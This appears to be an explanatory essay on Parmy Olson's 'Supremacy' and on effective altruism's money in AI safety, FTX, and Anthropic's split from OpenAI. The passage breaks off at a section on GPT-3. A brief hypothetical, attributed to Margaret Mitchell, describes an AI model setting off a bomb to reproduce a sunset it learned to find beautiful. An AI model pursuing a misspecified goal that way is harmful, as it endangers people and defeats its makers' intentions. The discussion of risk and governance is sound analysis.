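# Parmy Olson on effective altruism and the founding of Anthropic in "Supremacy"

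## What does "Supremacy" argue, and where do effective altruism and Anthropic come in?

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World* is a book by Parmy Olson, a London-based technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion who earlier reported for The Wall Street Journal and Forbes. It is a double biography of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Altman runs OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that now leads Google's work on AI. St. Martin's Press published the book in the United States on 10 September 2024, and Macmillan Business published it in Britain two days later. In December it won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award, worth £30,000 (Roush, 2024, *Bloomberg's Olson wins FT's Business Book of the Year*).

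Smaller parts of the book cover effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded after leaving OpenAI. Both bear on Olson's main question of who ends up controlling a technology that its builders say they are making for everyone.

### The argument

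Altman and Hassabis both wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Olson calls it "godlike software" in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*. In *The Race for AI Supremacy*, Justin Hendrix's (2024) interview with her for the site Tech Policy Press, she described it more modestly, as AI as capable as the human brain. She told Hendrix that within ten years the companies will probably have some combination of systems that people agree to call AGI, because the definition is broad enough to allow it.

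Both men gave the project a humanitarian purpose. Hassabis hoped AGI would cure diseases and answer deep scientific questions, and Altman hoped it would make everyone richer. Olson told Hendrix she was intrigued that both were "concerned not about killer robots, but about this corporate control of AI", and that both tried to design unusual forms of governance to prevent it.

As Wendy Grossman summarizes in net.wars' *Supremacy*, the cost of data, computing power and highly paid researchers then rose beyond what universities or ordinary venture capital could supply. The companies that could pay were the ones the two founders had hoped to keep from controlling the technology. Google bought DeepMind, and Microsoft financed OpenAI. Both companies answer to shareholders and aim for profit and growth, so the humanitarian goals faded and the planned oversight gave way.

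Olson calls this the "gravitational pull" of the big technology companies, and she told Hendrix that she saw no real "Machiavellian intent" in either man. They compromised because the money came with an owner or a partner whose interests differed from theirs. When Hendrix asked whether the labs could ever have kept their original ethical vision, she said, with some hedging, that in the world as it is the outcome may always have been inevitable. She also said that the book is really about governance, and that she would have titled it "Governance" if anyone would buy a book called that.

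That answer contains a historical claim about what happened to two laboratories and a more general claim that any laboratory needing this much money will go the same way. Olson supports the first with a lot of reporting. The second is an extrapolation from two cases, and Anthropic is the obvious third case.

### Two plans for oversight

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg, a research scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. Olson said on the podcast Keen On America that larger firms noticed how many of the best researchers worked there and offered DeepMind's staff two or three times their salaries. Hassabis concluded that he needed a rich backer or a buyer. Facebook offered $800 million, but DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of AGI if they ever built it, and Mark Zuckerberg refused. The founders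 sold to Google, which offered $650 million and accepted the board, though Olson said the board "never actually happened".

DeepMind's founders then tried to separate from Google. When Google reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, several of its projects became separate units, and executives told DeepMind that it could do the same. The founders spent years with lawyers designing what Olson, speaking to Hendrix, called a "global interest corporation", something between a charity and a United Nations agency. They planned a board of eminent outsiders and approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, among others. Some of those they asked agreed to serve. The founders flew the entire staff to Scotland to announce the plan.

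Olson said on Keen On America that Google signed a term sheet for it, promising $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet records what the parties intend but normally lets either side withdraw, and Google did so during the Covid pandemic. In an April meeting (Olson was unsure whether in 2020 or 2021), Hassabis told his staff that the negotiations were over. She attributes the failure partly to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, stepping down as chief executive. DeepMind's freedom inside Google had depended on Page's trust, which no contract had replaced, and Hassabis then lost his link to Google's top management.

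OpenAI had begun years before those negotiations collapsed, partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind, knew how advanced its research was and did not want Google to have sole control of AGI. He, Altman and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that would be open about its work and financially beholden to nobody. It was at a disadvantage from the start. In *Book Extract*, a passage from the book printed in Outlook Business, Olson describes a lab of about two dozen researchers in 2017, competing for engineers with a rival that could offer far more cash as well as Google stock. Hassabis used to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them of this. OpenAI's managers showed the emails to recruits as a sign that DeepMind took OpenAI seriously.

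Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as the law firm BCLP recounts in *Where dependence sits*, and a further $10 billion in 2023. In her own summary of the book, Olson writes that Altman "turned OpenAI into a for-profit company". More precisely, OpenAI created a profit-making arm that could take investment, and the nonprofit's board kept formal authority over it. OpenAI's case differs from DeepMind's in a way that matters for judging Anthropic. DeepMind never obtained the structure it wanted, while OpenAI had its structure from the start and, in Olson's account, Microsoft was gaining control anyway.

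According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Supremacy* (2024), Altman believed that the sooner OpenAI built the technology, the better for humanity, and this belief led him to Microsoft. If OpenAI's speed itself benefits humanity, then almost any deal that makes it faster can count as serving the mission, including one that weakens the safeguards. On this account, people could make such a deal without knowingly abandoning an ideal.

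### Sources and reception

Olson had covered the subject for years. At The Wall Street Journal she was the first to report DeepMind's secret effort to leave Google, and the $15 billion term sheet came from her later reporting for the book. Some of her sources, including Legg, speak on the record, but many do not. The Outlook Business extract attributes remarks to "someone close to OpenAI" and to unnamed former employees. This is normal in reporting on secretive companies, but it means readers can't check who had a grievance. The Financial Times praised her "exclusive access to a network of high-ranking sources", in a line the publisher reprints on NetGalley.

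Reviewers mostly liked the book. Booklist's *Book Review* (2024) gave it a starred review and saw both founders as idealists. Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy* called it accessible and insightful, and quoted Olson's conclusion that Altman and Hassabis joined a line of innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power". In Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, Andrew Hill, who organizes the Financial Times prize, described her account as a story of two men with a world-altering vision whom corporate interests had "corralled". Publishers Weekly enjoyed the portraits but noted that the supposed clash between the two men contains little direct conflict. The exception is a tense dinner in 2020 at which Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

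The harshest review came from Michael Hiltzik, business columnist of the Los Angeles Times. In *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, Hiltzik praised Olson's skill as a biographer and her success in chronicling a business battle still in progress. But he objected that she was so captivated by AI's potential that she gave little attention to the long history of failed predictions about thinking machines until about halfway through the book. He wondered whether the technology would fizzle out. Two years later, that doubt has held up poorly, and Olson's sense in 2024 that the field was moving unusually fast looks like the better judgment.

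Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, put a different version of the criticism to Olson, that she had not addressed the ethics of AI. She disagreed completely, saying that a section in the middle of the book deals with ethics and that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic". That is a fair answer to Keen's question, but Hiltzik's complaint was mainly about hype. She also mentioned that some readers found her too kind to the founders, and repeated that she did not think they had bad intentions.

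Andrew Fowlie (2026), in a blog post also titled *Supremacy*, is one such reader. He enjoyed the book but found it "overly trusting of both Altman and Hassabis and their stated ideals". This bothered him because the book also covers Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, who by Fowlie's account later indicated that he had exaggerated his belief in altruism. Bankman-Fried's example gives reason to doubt the ideals that Altman and Hassabis profess.

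Hassabis can at least be judged by his conduct. He and his co-founders spent years, and presumably a lot in legal fees, trying to put their technology beyond the control of the company that paid them. That is a lot of effort for someone who only wants to look principled, although the founders would also have benefited from independence with $15 billion attached. The evidence on Altman is thinner, and Olson gives reasons for doubt. She told Hendrix that Altman leans toward authority and controversy to "inoculate himself" against later challenges, and that his public enthusiasm for regulation went against what the head of a private company would typically want.

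Olson judges motives much more charitably than conduct. She writes that the ethics boards "turned out to be a whitewash", and Kirkus Reviews quotes her charge that high-tech firms "cut corners and misled the public about their products". Still, Fowlie's point matters for her thesis, because if Altman never cared much about nonprofit control, Microsoft's influence had less resistance to overcome and explains less of what happened at OpenAI.

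### Where effective altruism and Anthropic come in

Kirkus Reviews, Publishers Weekly and Hiltzik don't mention effective altruism or Anthropic, which suggests that neither is central to the book. The book discusses effective altruism mainly in chapter 14, "A Vague Sense of Doom", which covers the people and money behind fears of an AI catastrophe.

Effective altruists compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour is likely to do. Some practice "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Many hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability can be worth more than a large and certain benefit to people alive today. Reducing the risk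 from AI is then a natural use of money for those who think AI might cause extinction.

Olson sorts the people who worry about AI into two camps. She uses "AI safety" for work on preventing future catastrophe from very powerful AI, and "AI ethics" for work on present harms such as bias, misinformation and surveillance. Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a third-party digest of the book, puts Altman and Amodei in the first camp. The second includes Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two researchers whom Google fired after they helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The safety camp has far more money, much of it from billionaires. It overlaps with effective altruism, but a person can fear an AI catastrophe and have no interest in the rest of the movement's program.

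The labs also used the fear against each other, well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a member of OpenAI's board, tried to arrange a peacemaking dinner between Altman and Hassabis after a conference on AI safety. Altman disliked the idea. According to the Outlook Business extract, he argued that Hassabis was uncooperative and seemed unconcerned about the existential risks Altman was trying to prevent.

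Olson saw something religious in this. She told Hendrix about a former "hardcore effective altruist", raised as a Southern Baptist, who had worked with companies trying to build AGI. This person called AGI "rapture for nerds", an event that believers describe in the abstract and always expect in about five years. Olson found the same faith at DeepMind. A former executive recalled that managers there had once discussed not needing to raise money because AGI would abolish the economy. She argued that people inside such companies can believe in the goal so strongly that they stop noticing other consequences of the work.

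"Supremacy" treats Anthropic as a secondary part of the OpenAI story. Hendrix says Olson explains in chapter 11 how the labs became bound to big tech. That chapter most likely covers Anthropic's founding, since Amodei's group left OpenAI after Microsoft's first investment. The book later mentions Anthropic again as a recipient of big-tech money. Shortform lists $2 billion from Google and $1.3 billion from Amazon for Anthropic, alongside Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI.

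Whether those sums make Anthropic another instance of the gravitational pull depends on what independence means. A LessWrong reviewer of *The Infinity Machine*, a later book about Hassabis and DeepMind, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic show in hindsight that raising enough money as an independent company was "possible, but hard". That is right if independence means having no corporate owner, and it counts against the idea that DeepMind had to sell. But BCLP compares OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and finds that both, by different routes, made the AI company and its partner significantly interdependent. The two histories in *Supremacy* suggest that a harder test than ownership is whether the people who were supposed to restrain the company can still do so after it has taken the money.

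## How does Olson say effective altruism shaped AI safety, and does her case hold?

Olson presents effective altruism's influence on AI safety as the story of an idea that attracted a great deal of money. Chapter 14 starts with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, then turns to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found both the movement and the careers service 80,000 Hours. Olson then explains why the idea suited Silicon Valley and how billionaires' donations came to favor AI safety over AI ethics. She had made much of this argument in a 2023 Bloomberg column, *Don’t Go Down That AI Longtermism Rabbit Hole*, where she warned that the moral arithmetic of longtermism, followed to the extreme, "ultimately leads to neglecting current human suffering".

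### From earning to give to AI

MacAskill gave earning to give its best-known defense in a 2013 paper. Karen Hao explains his calculation in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI. MacAskill supposed that a graduate who gets rich can pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. He also assumed that half the good the graduate would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway. Together, these assumptions make the donor 40 times as useful as the charity worker (2 × 10 × 2). Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and the result does depend heavily on them. If the donor's charities were only twice as cost-effective, the donor would be eight times as useful.

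According to the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, and advised him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried founded FTX and later bought a stake in Anthropic.

Olson thinks this style of reasoning appealed to Silicon Valley's "detached engineer's mindset", which treats problems as code to debug and services to optimize. Elon Musk tweeted that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* was "a close match for my philosophy". The movement also encouraged donors to choose causes that are large in scale, tractable and neglected. In a 2018 talk quoted in *Gods and Demons*, MacAskill said the movement had converged on global health, factory farming and existential risks, which include rogue AI.

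The column's best evidence is the personal ties between OpenAI and its donor. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 because of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's executive director shared a house with two senior OpenAI researchers, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to a third OpenAI scientist. OpenAI then took money from Microsoft, which Olson says stands to profit from research into saving humanity from AI. She calls the circle of donors and recipients "almost incestuous". Her point would hold even if longtermism were true, because a donor who is right about the danger can still be badly placed to judge whether friends are reducing it.

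### Why the arithmetic favors extinction risk

This reasoning relies on expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome is multiplied by the probability that it happens. For example, a project that cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives, counting only the 8 billion people alive. If 100 trillion future people count equally, it would save another 100 million.

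Suppose the project costs $1 billion. On the first count, that is $125,000 per life, much more than a good malaria charity spends. On the second, it is about $10, far less than any malaria charity can manage. The ranking changes only because the second count includes future people.

Olson's version of the calculation compares the 7.8 billion people alive today with the 80 trillion who could be born. She says the cost of extinction is "essentially infinite", so even a tiny chance of it is an infinitely large problem. This is a mistake that makes longtermism look sillier than it is. If the stakes were infinite, every project with any chance of helping would have the same infinite value, and the calculation could not rank them. Longtermists use very large finite numbers, so they still have to argue about how much a given grant changes the odds. This is the weakest part of the calculation, because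 nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction.

She also wrote that computer scientists tend to agree the chance of AI wiping out humanity is tiny, and her case depends heavily on this claim. If a project could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million expected lives among people already born, so justifying it wouldn't require counting trillions of future people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can affect it, and less about moral philosophy than the column suggests. It was also easier to call the chance tiny in May 2023 than it is now, after three more years of rapid progress.

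### Parfit and Singer

The column is partly right that Parfit "first proposed" longtermism in 1984. In *Reasons and Persons* he argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all later generations. But the word "longtermism" came decades later, and Parfit distrusted simply adding up lives. He showed that doing so favors an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes, and called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader who knows him only as the source of the 80 trillion figure would miss that he found one of the main problems with it.

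Singer fits the story less well. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) notes that he wrote his essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" about a decade before his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, so the essay came well before Parfit's book. His 2009 book, *The Life You Can Save*, is about people who live in extreme poverty now. Singer holds that a stranger's distance does not weaken the duty to help, and longtermists apply the same thought to distance in time, but one can accept his claim without accepting theirs. According to Quillette, the charities at the top of GiveWell's list, the movement's best-known guide for donors, all work on global health.

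Fear of AI also had sources outside effective altruism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to Singer, to the existential-risk philosopher Nick Bostrom, and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which worried about superintelligent machines before effective altruism had a name. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, argues that longtermism came first and that ties to AI drove the movement's fundraising. If so, the movement did not begin with malaria nets and turn to AI only when billionaires got involved. Effective altruism gave people already worried about AI a philosophical vocabulary, recruits and far more money.

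### Who got how much

Olson contrasts budgets as evidence of the effect of that money. Her figures, as Shortform reports them in its summary of the book, are mostly accurate but not very comparable. The table sets them beside figures from the funders and recipients.

| Recipient | Figure in Shortform's summary | Funder's or recipient's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (safety) | $25 million from Vitalik Buterin, 2021 | $670.5 million in contributions from all donors, 2021 |
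| Center for AI Safety (safety) | $5 million, 2022 | $5.16 million, November 2022 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (safety) | $11 million | $11.96 million over five years from January 2021 |
| European Digital Rights (ethics) | $2.2 million to spend in 2023 | €2.05 million spent in 2024, comparable to 2023 |
| AI Now Institute (ethics) | under $1 million | unconfirmed |

The first row contains a large error that works against Olson's own case. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute announced a $25 million multi-year grant program, which also covered nuclear and biological risks. A gift from Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made the program possible, but the gift itself, made in another cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu, was many times larger. The institute's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show contributions of $482,000 in 2020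 and $670.5 million in 2021. On its *Finances* page, the institute names Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and says that part of the gift serves as an endowment. The amount seems to have surprised Buterin. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, he said in March 2026 that he had expected the institute to cash out no more than $10–25 million, but it cashed out about $500 million.

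Grant records support Olson's account of the two Open Philanthropy grants, but her comparison of one with European Digital Rights' annual spending is awkward. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives a sum close to hers. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, spreads the Berkeley money over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, roughly what European Digital Rights spends annually, but a reader who sees $11 million beside $2.2 million would think it was five times as much.

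European Digital Rights (EDRi) is also an odd choice for the other side of the comparison. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes work on encryption, spyware, digital identity and the regulation of online platforms, as well as AI. EDRi's budget is therefore larger than what the network spends on AI, but it excludes the separate budgets of its dozens of member groups.

Even so, the safety side was much richer. *Gods and Demons* cites estimates that funding for AI safety research connected to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Olson's claim of a wide gap holds, and the correct figure for Buterin's gift strengthens it.

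The gap may not have harmed AI ethics. Safety money would have crowded out ethics money only if it came from donors who would otherwise have funded work on bias or surveillance, and the two fields seem to have mostly different donors. EDRi lists the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the Open Society Foundations among its funders, and foundations supplied nearly 82 percent of its income in 2024. It also received about €116,000 from the European AI & Society Fund, which foundations set up to support civil society groups working on AI. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat the donors concerned with extreme risks as a separate philanthropic sector. EDRi's income also passed €2 million in 2024 for only the second time in more than twenty years, which suggests that funding for such work was not shrinking.

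The claim that AI safety drew attention away from AI ethics is more plausible. Olson told Hendrix in late 2024 that the ethics researchers she had heard so much from after ChatGPT's release seemed to have lost traction, though she said this impression might come from her own filter bubble. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which comes from the ethics side, criticizes leading figures in AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable. Yet EDRi and its allies, with a small fraction of the safety camp's money, got bans on some biometric mass surveillance into the European Union's AI Act, though with loopholes they dislike. The evidence for crowding out is thin, and at least in Europe, some evidence points against it.

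The two camps also differ less in their concerns than in their budgets. Margaret Mitchell, Olson's main witness for the ethics side, told her she entered the field in 2015 after realizing that an AI model could learn to find the colors of a sunset beautiful and then set off a bomb to reproduce them. This is very close to the fear behind much safety research, that a machine will pursue a goal its makers specified badly. Olson concedes in her column that the choice "doesn't have to be an either-or dilemma", and Mitchell thinks fixing present problems in training data would also help guard against some catastrophes.

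### Does a large goal excuse the means?

Olson concludes from this history that people with a large enough goal can excuse almost anything they do to reach it. She applies this conclusion to Bankman-Fried, Musk, and the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind.

Someone who expects to save 100 million lives may consider the theft of a few billion dollars minor by comparison. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* estimates the losses at roughly $8 billion to $10 billion. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts a year later, and he was sentenced to twenty-five years in prison.

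Bankman-Fried illustrates Olson's claim that a noble goal can lead people astray only if he believed in the goal. In direct messages with Kelsey Piper of Vox soon after FTX collapsed, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been "mostly a front". Many readers took this as proof that effective altruism was a cover for greed. The New Yorker's article treats that reading as suspiciously comfortable, because it relieves everyone else of the movement's demands. The reading also undercuts Olson's moral, because if the ethics was a front, no noble goal led him astray, and he belongs with the companies that give to charity to improve their image. A few messages sent just after his business failed can't settle whether he was sincere.

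The other examples have different weaknesses. Musk's tweet praising a book is poor evidence that the book's philosophy guided his conduct. Altman and Hassabis gave up planned safeguards in exchange for money, but they did so through lawful deals, and the goals they cited, abundance and scientific discovery, don't require effective altruism. If Olson is right about them, any grand purpose is dangerous when combined with a lot of power, and effective altruism is just one example.

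Within days of FTX's collapse, MacAskill wrote that "a clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and that the community had for years stressed honesty, integrity and respect for common-sense moral limits. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) asked how a movement that grew out of utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, could take that position. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* raised a similar puzzle. Singer (2022) made the problem worse in *Has FTX Collapse Discredited Effective Altruism* by defending effective altruists on the ground that sometimes the end does justify the means.

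The two replies are less opposed than they sound. Someone who cares only about consequences still has good reasons not to steal for charity: thieves get caught, the cause loses its reputation, and people misjudge their own cleverness. The FTX fraud bears this out, since it did enormous damage to the causes it was supposed to fund. But on this reasoning honesty is only nearly always the best choice, and a person with Bankman-Fried's confidence may decide that he has found the exception. MacAskill's reply deals with what the doctrine permits, and doesn't really answer Olson's worry about what people with a huge goal and little supervision will tell themselves. According to the New Statesman (2023), he did acknowledge that he had failed to heed concerns about the misuse of his ideas.

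One fraud can't refute a principle, but it can show how an institution behaves when a donor is generous, and the critics have better evidence on that point. Crary reported in 2023 that FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organization, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised. MacAskill also advised the Future Fund. This is the same kind of closed circle that Olson describes, with a different donor. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* argues that reliance on such donors ensured that the movement's politics would stay close to their interests. Wenar (2024), a philosopher, goes further and says that the movement's founders have always struggled to escape accountability, and that Bankman-Fried differs from them mainly because he now faces it.

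*How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), by a sympathetic insider, blames the movement's culture rather than earning to give or longtermism. That explanation seems to fit the evidence best. The movement prided itself on calculating risks, yet it let a man in a notoriously risky business become one of its largest donors and its most famous example. That was a serious failure of judgment, whether or not longtermism is right.

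Shortform's summary says the safety camp's leaders often pushed for minimal regulation when they raised their fears with Congress, which supports the suspicion that talk of doom serves the AI companies. Effective altruists also reply that the founders' fears are genuine. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites private conversations and old statements as evidence, and notes that the industry broadly opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed AI safety law. But an executive can be both afraid and self-interested, so this is a better reply to a charge of conspiracy than to Olson, who never doubted that the founders meant well.

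### The money in 2025 and 2026

Olson worried that AI safety money was too close to the industry, but David Sacks later attacked the same money as a threat to the industry. In November 2025 Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, according to Fortune (2025). A statement defending Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks.

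Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported AI safety less automatically than its large grants suggest. In October 2023 it gave the Center for AI Safety a $1.87 million "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* pointed out that it had given far more to global health than to AI. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. Buterin has distanced himself from the institute's turn toward political advocacy.

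Far larger sums may come from people the AI boom has made rich. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that much of this money will pass through a few advisers close to the movement, including Coefficient Giving and Longview. The writer Nan Ransohoff predicted in May 2026 that AI would soon generate "hundreds of billions in new philanthropic funding". McIntire, in *Always Be Closing*, calls such projections worthless because they depend on guesses about future profits and how much of them the owners will keep. Even a small part of that total would dwarf every grant in Olson's chapter. It would also tighten the closed circle she describes, because groups that exist to warn about AI companies would depend on money made from those companies' shares. The Future of Life Institute already refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI.

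## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, and what did Bankman-Fried's money do?

The circle of donors, friends and researchers that Olson describes around OpenAI broke apart at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, the company's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. A little over a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in it. Olson accepts much of the familiar explanation that the group left over safety, but she adds a desire for money as a motive. Later reporting also describes years of personal quarrels, which she barely mentions.

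### Olson's account of the departure

Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian translation of *Supremacy*, begins the story in chapter 11 with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. People who worked at OpenAI at the time told her that many of their colleagues welcomed the deal because a rich partner made the company more likely to be able to keep paying them. But according to someone who heard him, Amodei told colleagues that OpenAI was building AI for humanity while becoming a supplier to a company that wanted to maximize its profits, and he couldn't see how the two fit together.

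He and Daniela, who ran OpenAI's policy and safety teams, also worried about releasing the larger language models. Nobody on their teams knew what would happen once the public could use them, and a lab that depended on Microsoft might feel pressure to release them before testing them properly. Altman asked Reid Hoffman to smooth things over. Hoffman told Amodei to trust the process, because this was how OpenAI would fulfill its mission, but the siblings noticed that Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board.

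Up to this point Olson's version is close to the familiar one, but she adds that safety and commercialization were not the founders' only reasons for leaving, and that even the people most worried about AI were opportunists. Amodei had watched Altman raise a billion dollars and could guess that more money was available. He had played a main part in building OpenAI's language models, and now he could build them at his own company.

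Her evidence for this is thin. She quotes an unnamed Anthropic founder, who recalled thinking that a clever new organization could quickly do as well as the established ones, and that the group should start one with safety research at its center. This shows that the founders thought a new lab was feasible, but not that they left for the money. Olson seems to infer that motive from the fact that investors later backed them. The inference has some basis, since people who wanted only to study safety could have joined a university. But the founders believed that they needed to build powerful models to study them, and that belief would also have led them to start a company.

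In her chapter, Olson describes Altman and Amodei as disagreeing about strategy. She says little about Altman's character, and a reader would not guess that Amodei had come to think him dishonest.

### Distrust and old quarrels

Karen Hao makes that distrust central in *Gods and Demons*, where she calls the split "The Divorce" and traces it to a fundamental disagreement about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. Amodei took it very seriously, and this changed how he saw Altman's conduct. He thought Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal, and that Altman told people whatever would win their agreement, so they realized too late that he had misled them. A boss's dishonesty would be an ordinary complaint in most industries, but for someone who thinks the product could end civilization, it is a safety problem.

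Amodei's notes describe such an episode. He confronted Altman over a provision that he thought betrayed most of OpenAI's charter, the 2018 statement of principles in which the company promised not to help concentrate power. Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Keach Hagey's 2026 report for The Wall Street Journal, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, is unflattering to everyone involved. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. The quarrels she describes began well before Microsoft's investment, and most of them involve Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president.

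In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 employees lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

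Amodei stayed at OpenAI in 2018 because Altman promised him that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. When Brockman wanted to join the language model project, Amodei refused. Daniela, who was leading the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Amodei told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman either, which mortified Radford.

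Some of the quarrels were about credit. Amodei was angry that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman promoted him in November 2019, the email to the board said that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

A few months later Altman summoned the siblings and accused them of scheming to turn the board against him by getting colleagues to complain about him. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela brought in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The siblings started shouting. By March 2020 the executives were writing reviews of one another, and Brockman used his review of Daniela to accuse her of creating bureaucracy to get her way.

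Some of the quarrels were about safety in the broad sense, so the talk of safety was more than a cover for an office feud. Who may buy AGI and whether the head of the lab keeps his promises are serious questions. Other quarrels, like the one about Obama, look like plain vanity.

The timing counts against Olson's emphasis on Microsoft. Amodei asked for his promotion a few months after the Microsoft deal, and he stayed for another year. In late 2020 Altman went to his house to ask him not to leave. Amodei replied that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Hagey does not report that he asked for any change to the partnership with Microsoft. Reporting to the board would have put him beyond Altman's authority and under a body whose only duty was to OpenAI's mission, so the demand fits concern about safety as well as a desire for power.

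Amodei has rejected Olson's main explanation. In November 2024, two months after *Supremacy* came out, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was false that the group had left because it disliked the Microsoft deal. He also denied that they left because they opposed commercialization, since he had helped to commercialize GPT-3. He said his concern was how a company did these things. By then Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Google and Amazon, which gave him a reason to play down any earlier objection to big technology companies. The promotion is better evidence than his later statements, and it supports his account.

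So does a memo he wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI, which Hagey describes. In it, he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which improve the world by selling useful products, and "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Olson is therefore right that the founders meant to do business from the start, but the memo doesn't support her suggestion that business was why they left.

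In all of these accounts, the founders took the danger of AI seriously. Olson and Hao also describe friction over the Microsoft deal, which Hagey doesn't mention. Distrust of Altman seems to explain the most. It explains why a deal that Amodei could accept in 2019 looked worse in 2020, and why he wanted a different line of authority rather than a different partner. Olson may have lacked sources for it, since much of the detail came out only after her book. But she did give a motive besides safety, and there is less evidence for it than for distrust of Altman.

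### The people who left had built GPT-3

Critics who share the founders' fear of AI raise a harder objection, which is that Amodei and several colleagues did more than almost anyone to speed up the technology they worried about.

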